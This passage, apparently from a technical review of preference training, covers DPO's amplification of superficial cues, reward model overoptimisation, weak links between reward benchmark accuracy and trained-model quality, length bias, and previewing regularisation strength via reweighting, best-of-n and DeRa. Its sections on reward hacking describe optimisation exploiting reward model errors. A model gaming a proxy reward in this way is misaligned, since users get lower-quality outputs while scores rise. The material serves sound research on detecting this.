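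DPO training can greatly exaggerate such a cue. Its optimum raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 for the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the optimum multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. This happens whether the response is more common because it is better or because it begins with a polite phrase. A real run stops well short of the optimum but moves in the same direction.

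Another explanation is that the chosen responses were no better than the model's usual ones, because asking a model to be helpful may change its responses little. In that case, checking the mean reward before training would have revealed the problem. Superficial cues would be harder to catch, since a reward model might also score the polite phrases highly.

This experiment isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because Chen and colleagues report reward accuracy from training but not reward model scores for the opposing-prompt responses. It shows that easily separated pairs can be useless, but not that choosing by mean reward would have failed. Scoring both kinds of data with ArmoRM would settle that, and generating 100 pairs for it would take only a few GPU-minutes.

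### Overoptimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward (the reward model's score) lowers the true reward (the quality people care about).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against a smaller model and checked what happened to the gold score. One way of optimising was best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

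$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the KL divergence is that of the selected responses from the model's ordinary ones. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave higher gold scores. The size of the language model made little difference, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they tested only two language model sizes. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no equally clear law for its effect.

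DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar degradation in DPO and related methods when the trained model moves far from the reference model. Model size may matter more for these methods than it did for Gao and colleagues, because *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that a 6.9B model overoptimised less than a 1B model under such methods.

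Picking one of six steering strengths puts much less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, since training can search through all possible responses for ones that the reward model overrates. But a mild form of the problem remains. Suppose a setting's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and that $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a setting with score $s$ is then

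$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;s.$$

If quality and error vary equally across settings, half of the top-scoring setting's apparent lead is error. That setting is still the best choice, because a higher score means higher quality on average. Choosing the top score fails only when the error is systematic, for instance if stronger steering makes responses steadily more effusive and the reward model rates effusiveness more highly than people do.

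Existing results on data generation show little sign of reward over-optimization, where the reward score keeps rising while quality falls. In ICON², mean reward itself fell once positive steering became too strong. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the highest-scoring of 200 samples was still among the best choices for the chosen response. By the standard formula for best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, selecting from 200 samples produces a KL divergence of up to 4.3, compared with 0.8 for selecting from five. The harm in that study came from using the lowest-scoring of the 200 as the rejected response.

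The researchers' rule is therefore to take the chosen response from all the samples and use the lowest-scoring of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as an effective stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. It is typically closer to the mean than that, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

### Reward model benchmarks

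Most reward model benchmarks measure ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the reward model gives the preferred response the highest score. Several recent studies have found that this accuracy is only weakly related to the quality of models after training.

*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the Pearson correlation (computed from values instead of ranks) between accuracy and performance after RLHF was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On the first, HelpSteer3, all the reward models' accuracies were between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range can lower the correlation, so accuracy might still distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

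*R-Align* proposes a stricter score that also checks the reward model's written reasons. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with later performance. That is a large improvement, but the result comes from the paper that introduced the score. The score also can't be used for ordinary reward models like ArmoRM, which output numbers without reasons.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences and compares the rankings with the results of best-of-n and of PPO:

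| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-n | Rank correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

All the unrounded values are multiples of 1/35, as Spearman's formula produces for six untied reward models. If there were six, a random ordering would match or beat the highest value, 0.37, about one time in four. The new benchmark may be better than the other two, but these results don't show that it can predict anything.

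Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why accuracy might be a poor guide. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their setting, the logit of response $y$ (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the model's average reward.

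Suppose a model gives a poor response (reward 0) 69% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 30% of the time, and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.102 and the excellent one's at 0.008, so training mostly promotes the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01. The excellent response's logit then grows at 0.010 while the other two fall, so the error helps training even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

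Some reward model errors do almost no harm, such as misjudging a response that the language model would hardly ever produce. Shang and colleagues therefore weighted errors by how much harm they expected them to do. The weighted measures typically correlated better with performance after RLHF across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though the correlation could still be weak. The best reward model for training one language model may not be the best for another.

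All three studies compare reward models that provide the reward during training. Accuracy may be even less useful for choosing a reward model to rank data-generation settings, because averaging scores over hundreds of responses mostly cancels random errors but not systematic ones. A reward model that gets 25% of pairs wrong at random could still rank the settings correctly, while one that gets only 15% wrong, always in favour of the longer response, could misrank settings that produce responses of different lengths.

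A large gap between the scores of a dataset's chosen and rejected responses doesn't guarantee reliable scores on new responses either. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the post-training of an open model, compares several datasets using another Skywork reward model. HelpSteer3 had the largest average gap. But its prompts were broader and more complex than those of the other datasets, and the reward model had trouble consistently scoring the answers that the model in training gave to them.

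### Length and circular scoring

Length is the most familiar source of systematic error. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reproduce a gold reward using only interpretable features. This required rewarding relevant, sufficiently long responses to open-ended questions and consistent answers to closed ones. Models trained on this simple reward were competitive with models trained on strong open reward models.

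So a fair part of what a reward model measures may be relevance and length. Rewarding length isn't always a fault, because a longer answer to an open question is often more useful. Even so, *Rufus-Air* subtracted a length penalty from the reward during RLHF.

Anyone who ranks settings by reward should also record the average response length for each setting. If the top setting has the longest responses, it is worth repeating the comparison on responses of similar length. If that setting's lead disappears, the reward model was probably rewarding length.

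A less obvious problem arises when the same reward model labels the training pairs, chooses the setting and judges the result. Suppose each setting's score before training is $q + e$, where $e$ is the reward model's bias towards that setting's style. The trained model picks up the style, so its score afterwards is $q' + e$, where $q'$ is its true quality. Even if $q$ and $q'$ are unrelated, the two scores have a correlation of

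$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

assuming that $q$ and $q'$ vary equally and neither is related to $e$. If the bias varies as much as quality does, the correlation is 0.5, and the proxy appears to work when it predicts nothing of value.

Kim and colleagues measure the success of their improved data partly by the rise in reward, and the main text of their paper names only the reward model that selected the data. Those reward figures would have risen even if training had only taught the model to produce what that reward model scores highly. The comparison in *Finding the Sweet Spot* is safer because ArmoRM chose the pairs and AlpacaEval's judge scored the trained models. Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval results have the same advantage. Using a separate judge is only partial protection, because a reward model and a judge can both give higher scores to long answers.

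Factual errors can also pass from one stage to the next. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* gives an example from a dataset made for SimPO, in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, although the language model's own probabilities favoured the correct answer. If the same reward model had also judged the finished model, learning the wrong answer would have improved its score.

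### How to test a proxy

A proper test of a proxy has to train every candidate, including the ones it ranks last. The researchers should first fix the reward model, the number of prompts and any threshold. They should then score every setting on the same prompts and publish the ranking before training a model with each setting, keeping $\beta$, the learning rate and everything else the same. A judge other than the reward model should score the trained models, with human ratings for at least some of the responses. The results should include the rank correlation, the regret and the underlying differences in final score.

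The number of candidates determines how much the correlation can show. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the correlation must reach roughly these values:

| Candidates | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

With six candidates, a useful but imperfect proxy would often fail this test. Chen and colleagues' mean rewards pass it for the six positive strengths, where their correlation with the six-benchmark average is 0.94, but fail it for the negative strengths, where the correlation is 0.77.

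Random variation in training also makes a proxy harder to test. Suppose the variance of the candidates' true scores is four times the variance of the noise from the training seed. With one run per candidate, even a perfect proxy would have an expected correlation of only about 0.89 with the measured scores. Averaging three runs per candidate would raise that to about 0.96.

Training twelve candidates with three seeds each takes 36 runs. At the 8 GPU-hours per run estimated earlier for an 8B model and 20,000 pairs, this takes about 290 GPU-hours before evaluation. Repeating the test at another learning rate and $\beta$ would double that, but would show whether the best data-generation setting depends on them.

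Of the experiments so far, *Finding the Sweet Spot* comes closest to this design, since its researchers trained a model on every candidate dataset. But they used the results to find their rule rather than to test a ranking fixed beforehand. They then tried the rule with a second reward model, from the Skywork series, and report that it worked there too.

The proxy should also have to beat a simple alternative that needs no scoring. For ICON², the alternative could be reusing the strengths 0.1 and −0.05 on every new model, as Chen and colleagues did with Qwen2. If scoring new candidates doesn't find better settings than those, it isn't worth even an hour of GPU time.

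## Can the effect of regularisation strength be seen without training a model for each value?

A practitioner can estimate the effect of another $\beta$ from the reference model's own responses or from a single trained model, because the formula for the optimum applies to any $\beta$. The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Reward scores taken before training still can't rank values of $\beta$ directly.

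### Reweighting the reference model's responses

The estimate that needs no training starts with $n$ responses to one prompt, drawn from the reference model and scored by a reward model. Response $i$ gets the weight $w_i = \exp(r_i/\beta)$, which is proportional to how much more often the optimum would produce it. The optimum's expected reward and its KL divergence from the reference model are then approximately

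$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\hat R}{\beta} - \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

The average weight in the second formula estimates $Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ differs between prompts, the calculation has to be done separately for each prompt and the results then averaged.

Suppose a prompt has four responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, so the optimal policy produces them 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% of the time. The expected reward rises from 1.5 to 2.49, at a KL divergence of 0.44. Halving $\beta$ squares every weight, which raises the reward to 2.84 and the divergence to 0.93. Halving $\beta$ therefore adds much less reward than the initial move from the reference model to $\beta = 1$, for a slightly larger increase in divergence.

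These figures alone can't select a value of $\beta$, because the expected reward always rises as $\beta$ falls. Choosing one takes a second opinion on the same responses, such as scores from a judge model. Suppose the reward model overrates the last response, and the true qualities of the four are 0, 1, 2 and 1:

| β | Expected reward | KL divergence | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
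| 2 | 2.08 | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 2.98 | 1.29 | 1.02 |

True quality peaks at a $\beta$ of about 1.1 and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. The judge needs to score each response only once, because trying another $\beta$ just means recalculating the weights.

The peak has a simple description. If $t$ is the true quality, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[t]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(t, r),$$

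where the expectation and the covariance are both taken under the optimum for that $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ helps as long as better-scoring responses still tend to be better among those that the optimum produces. It starts to do harm once that relationship reverses. Replacing $t$ with $r$ turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative, and this is why the reward can only rise.

The weights depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them by a constant, as Chen and colleagues appear to have done, would change every weight. For RLHF, the right scale is that of the reward used in training. DPO has no explicit reward, so the nearest equivalent is a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. With any other reward model, the curve may have the right shape but its points may be matched to the wrong values of $\beta$.

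Even so, the curve of reward against KL divergence is a useful benchmark, because no model can get a higher reward from the same reward model at the same divergence. If a trained model falls far below the curve, changing $\beta$ is unlikely to close the gap, and the learning rate or the length of the run is a more likely cause.

### When a few responses carry most of the weight

The example works because it includes every possible response. A real model can produce an enormous number of responses, and a sample contains few of those the optimum would favour. As $\beta$ falls, those few take up a growing share of the total weight, until the estimate depends on a handful of responses.

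A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single response has all the weight. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the formulas for 1,000 responses work out as follows:

| β | Optimum's mean reward, in standard deviations above the reference | KL divergence of the optimum | Effective sample size |
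|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 779 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | Too few to use |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the optimum's average reward is four standard deviations above the reference model's mean. Only about one in 32,000 responses from the reference model scores that high, and the best of 1,000 is typically around 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A weighted average can't exceed the highest reward in the sample, so the estimate comes out too low even if every response is scored accurately.

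The estimated KL divergence also cannot exceed $\log n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 responses and 13.8 for a million. Both estimates therefore level off as $\beta$ falls, and a practitioner could mistake this for a sign that lowering $\beta$ further makes little difference. Reporting the effective sample size next to each estimate would expose the mistake.

This ceiling rules out many of the values people use. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, the trained model had a KL divergence of 0.54 per token. That would add up to 54 over a 100-token response, and raising the ceiling that high would take more than $10^{23}$ responses to each prompt. Reweighting can preview a model that stays close to its reference, but most DPO models probably move too far for this to work.

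### Best-of-n as a preview

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, gives a similar preview in actual text that people can read and judges can compare. Raising $n$ has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

In the four-response example, best-of-4 returns the top response unless all four draws miss it, which happens with probability $0.75^4$, or 32%. Its expected reward is 2.62 at a KL divergence of 0.59. The exact optimum at the same divergence, where $\beta$ is about 0.8, has an expected reward of 2.63.

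*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers give as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 the formula gives 0.64, a little above the true 0.59. The gap can be much larger. In the paper's example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

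The bound is nearly exact when drawing the same response twice is very unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the bound and the true value is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no response has a probability above $\delta$. Each long chat answer usually has a low enough probability, but short answers often don't, so the formula would be misleading for a model that only labels sentence pairs as paraphrases or not.

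Best-of-n also needs exponentially more responses as the KL divergence grows. By the formula, a divergence of 5 takes about 400 responses per prompt, and a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000. At small divergences its steps are coarse, because $n$ must be a whole number. Going from one response to two moves the divergence from 0 to as much as 0.19.

Two variants of best-of-n allow finer control. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, which applies the reweighting calculation to generating text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution, adds one so that there is always at least one response, and keeps the best response. Adjusting the average number of responses changes the KL divergence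 smoothly.

Khalaf and colleagues compared best-of-Poisson with the exact optimum with the same expected reward, and found that the KL divergences differed by at most 0.007. They suggest using the method to move between policies instead of fine-tuning a new model for each regularisation strength. They assume, though, that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as they are after conversion to percentiles. With percentiles as rewards, the method approximates the optimum for the percentile, whereas RLHF normally maximises the raw reward. A practitioner who finds a good setting this way learns roughly how far a model should move from its reference, but still has to work out which $\beta$ would move it that far.

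### Choosing n without exploiting the reward model

A larger $n$ also makes it more likely that a response is chosen because the reward model overrated it, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" proves that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has a single turning point. If it rises and then falls, a simple numerical search can find the single peak. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both reward model scores and true scores, and solves for the parameter value at which the true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is where the covariance between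 the true reward and the reward model's percentile score reaches zero.

HedgeTune needs some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a judge model or from a reward model that would take too much compute to run on every response.

In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and made the reward model wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. When the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached around 50. A reward model with this flaw would look very accurate when averaged over all 60,000 responses, but selection favours the high-scoring responses that it gets wrong.

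A second, more realistic test followed Gao and colleagues in training small reward models on a large one's labels, in some cases with 25% of the labels flipped. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, Khalaf and colleagues found the value of $n$ at the peak, and soft best-of-n could keep the true reward at its peak even with a larger $n$. When a small reward model always disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was no selection.

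Softer selection doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions, with a verifier scoring each candidate action for safety and task progress. It compares four degrees of soft selection with ordinary best-of-n, using 75 candidates on 60 cases, repeated ten times. No single degree did best on both measures for every type of verifier error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

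These experiments use best-of-n to select better outputs from a fixed model. They don't test whether the $n$ at the peak leads to a good $\beta$ for a training run, so best-of-n remains untested for that purpose. It may be most useful as a warning. If a judge's scores already start to fall at an $n$ of 10, where the KL divergence is at most 1.4, training much further against the same reward model is risky.

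### One trained model for every value of β

Sampling from the reference model fails at low $\beta$ because good responses are too rare. A preference-trained model produces them much more often. Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment (DeRa) uses one such model to imitate others trained at different regularisation strengths.

Suppose training at $\beta$ has reached its optimum, $\pi^*_\beta$. By the formula for the optimum, the ratio $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Raising it to the power $\lambda$ gives $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is the factor that belongs to a regularisation strength of $\beta/\lambda$. So

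$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models and correspond to a larger $\beta$ than the one used in training, while values above 1 extrapolate to a smaller $\beta$. The formula does not contain the reward, so the method works on a DPO model that never had a reward model, and the scale of the rewards does not matter.

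Here is the calculation for the four responses, starting from a model trained at $\beta = 1$ and using $\lambda = 2$ to reach $\beta = 0.5$:

| Reward | Reference | Trained at β = 1 | Ratio | Ratio squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 25% | 8.7% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 23.7% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 64.4% | 2.58 | 6.63 | 86.5% |

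The last column has an expected reward of 2.84 and a KL divergence of 0.93, the same values that the reweighting calculation gave for $\beta = 0.5$.

For a real model, the rescaling step would again require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues avoid it by applying the same formula to each token instead of the whole response. DeRa runs both models on the text so far, mixes their logits for the next token, and turns the result into probabilities with the softmax function:

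$$\hat\pi(\,\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_t^{\mathrm{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_t^{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $h_t$ stands for a model's logits at position $t$. It then samples a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

### What the token-level version loses

Mixing token by token isn't the same as reweighting whole responses, because the right probability for an early token depends on what comes after it. For example, suppose each of the four responses has two tokens. The two that start with A have rewards of 0 and 3, and the two that start with B have rewards of 1 and 2.

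At $\beta = 1$, the trained model starts with A 67.6% of the time. Mixing logits with $\lambda = 2$ raises this to 81.3%, but the true optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ starts with A 86.7% of the time. The difference arises because the trained model's probability for A depends on how it continues at $\beta = 1$, where the bad ending follows A about one time in twenty. At $\beta = 0.5$ that ending almost disappears, so A is a better choice than it was at $\beta = 1$. Mixing logits token by token doesn't account for this, and its expected reward is 2.78, compared with 2.84 for the true optimum.

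The mixing is exact for the last token because no tokens follow it. It would also be exact for every token if A led to rewards of 0 and 1 and B to rewards of 2 and 3, because each token would then add a fixed amount to the reward regardless of the other token. The approximation should therefore work best for qualities that build up steadily over a response, such as politeness, and worst where an early choice helps only if the rest of the response goes well, as in a mathematical argument.

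Interpolation also has an error, but it is smaller in this example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the token-level version has an expected reward of 2.11, compared with 2.08 for the true optimum at $\beta = 2$. Theory doesn't determine whether such errors add up or cancel over the hundreds of tokens in a real response, so finding out requires a comparison with retrained models.

### Tests against retrained models

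Liu and colleagues first made this comparison on a toy problem. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to summarise news articles with PPO and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The reward was 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. The realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards as $\lambda$ varied, and their summaries had similar length distributions. In both sets of models, the summaries got worse as the length reward rose.

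The main test used Reddit posts. The researchers trained T5-Large with a policy gradient method, again at $\beta = 0.1$. They then applied DeRa with $\lambda$ values of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to $\beta$ values of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. They also trained a separate model for each $\beta$. A PaLM 2 model then compared the summaries of 1,000 posts.

The win rates of the realigned and retrained models generally agreed well, even at $\lambda$ values above 1. The DeRa results suggested that $\beta = 0.1$ was too strong for this task, and models retrained with a lower $\beta$ did win more often.

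The researchers also used a stricter measure, counting how often each model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the other summary. Realigned and retrained models scored similarly when $\lambda$ was small, but the gap widened as $\lambda$ grew. Win rates may have hidden this difference because a judge sees only the summaries a model writes.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, also trained at $\beta = 0.1$, DeRa indicated that a *larger* $\beta$ would be better. So on the same task, 0.1 was too strong for one training method and too weak for another. This is a good reason not to copy $\beta$ from work that used a different method, and a preview like DeRa can detect the mismatch after a single training run.

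In a third experiment, a PaLM 2 model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At $\lambda = 0.011$ it invented content, and at 2 it invented less. At 5 it copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence. The results are example responses, with no comparison to retrained models, so they show that $\lambda$ changes behaviour in the expected way but not that a given $\lambda$ matches a particular $\beta$.

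The most practical demonstration used Zephyr-7b, an open chat model already trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Liu and colleagues tried eleven values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 and scored each on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The original setting was about the best, but $\lambda = 0.5$ came close. Since preference training tends to damage mathematical ability, they guessed that the stronger regularisation at $\lambda = 0.5$ would preserve more of it, and they retrained the model at $\beta = 0.2$ to test this.

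| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, and recovered almost three quarters of the loss in mathematics. A search by chat score alone would have kept $\beta = 0.1$. The researchers could have used DeRa to test the guess about mathematics before retraining, by running GSM8K at each $\lambda$, but they don't report doing so.

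For most of these comparisons, the evidence is a set of curves that lie close together. Liu and colleagues report no rank correlation or regret, and the text models they retrained at several regularisation strengths were small by current standards. They retrained Zephyr-7b, which is larger, at only one new value.

### What it costs

DeRa runs two models to generate each token, which doubles the time and memory needed for decoding. Averaging the two models' weights into a single model avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. They recommend using DeRa to find promising regularisation strengths and then retraining only at those. The retrained model runs at normal speed, and retraining also checks DeRa's prediction.

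The doubled decoding compute is small next to a training run. At Chen and colleagues' generation speed for an 8B model, answering 1,000 prompts at each of ten values of $\lambda$ would take about 6 GPU-hours, including the doubling. One of Mahadik and colleagues' 8B training runs took 105 GPU-hours. Searching ten values of $\beta$ would take about 1,050 GPU-hours with separate runs, compared with roughly 216 for one initial run, the DeRa sweep and one retrained model. The judge still has to score the answers for every $\lambda$, so the amount of evaluation hardly changes.

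### Image models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, a diffusion model defines a normal distribution over slightly less noisy versions of the image, instead of a distribution over possible next tokens.

Mixing two normal distributions by the DeRa formula gives another normal distribution, so the calculation at each step is exact. When the two original distributions have the same variance, the new mean is $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\mu_{\mathrm{aligned}}$. The approximation comes from applying the formula to each step instead of the finished image, much as DeRa applies it to each token.

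The tests of DeRaDiff are more systematic than those of DeRa. Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an open image model, with a version of DPO at six values of $\beta$ from 500 to 10,000. (These values are large because $\beta$ has a different scale in this objective.) They used each trained model to imitate the other five, generated images for 500 prompts, and compared the average scores with those of the model trained at the target value. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the average score for two reward models, PickScore and HPS v2, and for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

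| Model | Measure | λ between 0 and 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | PickScore | 0.15% | 2.13% |
| SDXL | HPS v2 | 0.26% | 1.39% |
| SDXL | CLIP | 0.43% | 1.34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 0.33% | 1.04% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS v2 | 0.43% | 0.86% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.45% | 2.07% |

Extrapolation is less accurate in every row, by a factor of 2 to 14. The step-by-step approximation, or training that hadn't reached its optimum, seems a more likely cause than an invalid variance. Manujith and colleagues point out that the mixed distribution may not have a valid variance when $\lambda$ is above 1. But that can't be the explanation when the two models share the same variance, as their main derivation assumes, because the mixture then has that variance at every $\lambda$.

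Errors of a fraction of a percent sound tiny, but the scores of the trained models hardly differ either. These are the PickScore results when the model trained at $\beta = 2{,}000$ imitates the others:

| | β = 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at this β | 0.2273 | 0.2314 | 0.2313 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2308 |
| DeRaDiff | 0.2243 | 0.2296 | 0.2313 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2305 |

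Apart from the model trained at 500, the trained models all score within 0.0006 of each other. The proxy's average error for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is 0.0004, which is too large to order them reliably. The rank correlation between the two rows is 0.37, even though it includes the 2,000 column, where the two match by definition. The corresponding correlation is 1 for HPS v2 and 0.06 for CLIP.

The regret is still low, at about 0.02 for PickScore, 0 for HPS v2 and less than 0.1 for CLIP. DeRaDiff correctly shows that 500 is a bad choice, and almost any other value would work. A proxy that only rules out the bad end of the range is useful, but these results don't show that it could find the best value where the differences between values matter more.

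The errors also tend to be underestimates. Across all the extrapolated SDXL cases, DeRaDiff's approximation scored lower on average than the trained model by all three measures. For example, its approximation of $\beta = 1{,}000$ from the 2,000 model had a PickScore of 0.2296, the second lowest of the six, while the model trained at that value had the highest. Someone relying on the approximation would have concluded that going below 2,000 was harmful.

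It therefore makes sense to train the one model at the low end of the plausible range and interpolate upwards. This can work even if that model was regularised too weakly. Manujith and colleagues took SDXL models with exaggerated colours and contrast, trained at $\beta$ values of 250, 500 and 750, and used each to imitate the model trained at 2,000. They compared the images with the 2,000 model's by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Interpolation reduced the distance from 73.0 to 50.7 for the model trained at 250, from 61.6 to 47.1 for the one at 500, and from 50.0 to 48.4 for the one at 750. The paper doesn't give the distance between two sets of images from the 2,000 model itself, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining distance is a real difference between the models.

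This advice needs more caution for language models. The tests of DeRa started from $\beta = 0.1$, and low values of $\beta$ in DPO also make results vary more from run to run. A starting model from an unrepresentative run would distort the preview at every $\lambda$.

Training SDXL at one value of $\beta$ took about 336 GPU-hours. Manujith and colleagues calculate that replacing $N$ runs with one saves $1 - 1/N$ of the training compute, or 67% for three values, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Retraining at the chosen value, as Liu and colleagues advise, reduces the saving to $1 - 2/N$, or 33%, 60% and 80%, not counting the compute needed to generate and score the images.

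### When training stops short of the optimum

Both methods assume that the trained model has reached the optimum for its $\beta$. If it has, halving $\beta$ doubles the margin $\Delta$ on every preference pair, and setting $\lambda = 2$ in the exact formula does the same. Training usually stops before the optimum, often after one pass through the data.

Suppose a short DPO run at $\beta = 0.02$ ends with a margin of 5 on a typical pair. $\beta\Delta$ is then only 0.1, so the loss has barely begun to level off. With AdamW, a run at $\beta = 0.01$ would take almost the same steps and also end with a margin of about 5. DeRa with $\lambda = 2$, which is meant to preview that second run, would produce a margin of around 10 and so overstate the effect of halving $\beta$.

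A group that has already trained two models at different values of $\beta$ can check for this without further training by measuring both models' margins on held-out pairs. If the margins are roughly inversely proportional to $\beta$, realignment is likely to be a fair guide to the effect of $\beta$. If they are nearly equal, the learning rate and the length of the run are determining how far the model moves, and $\lambda$ doesn't correspond to any particular $\beta$.

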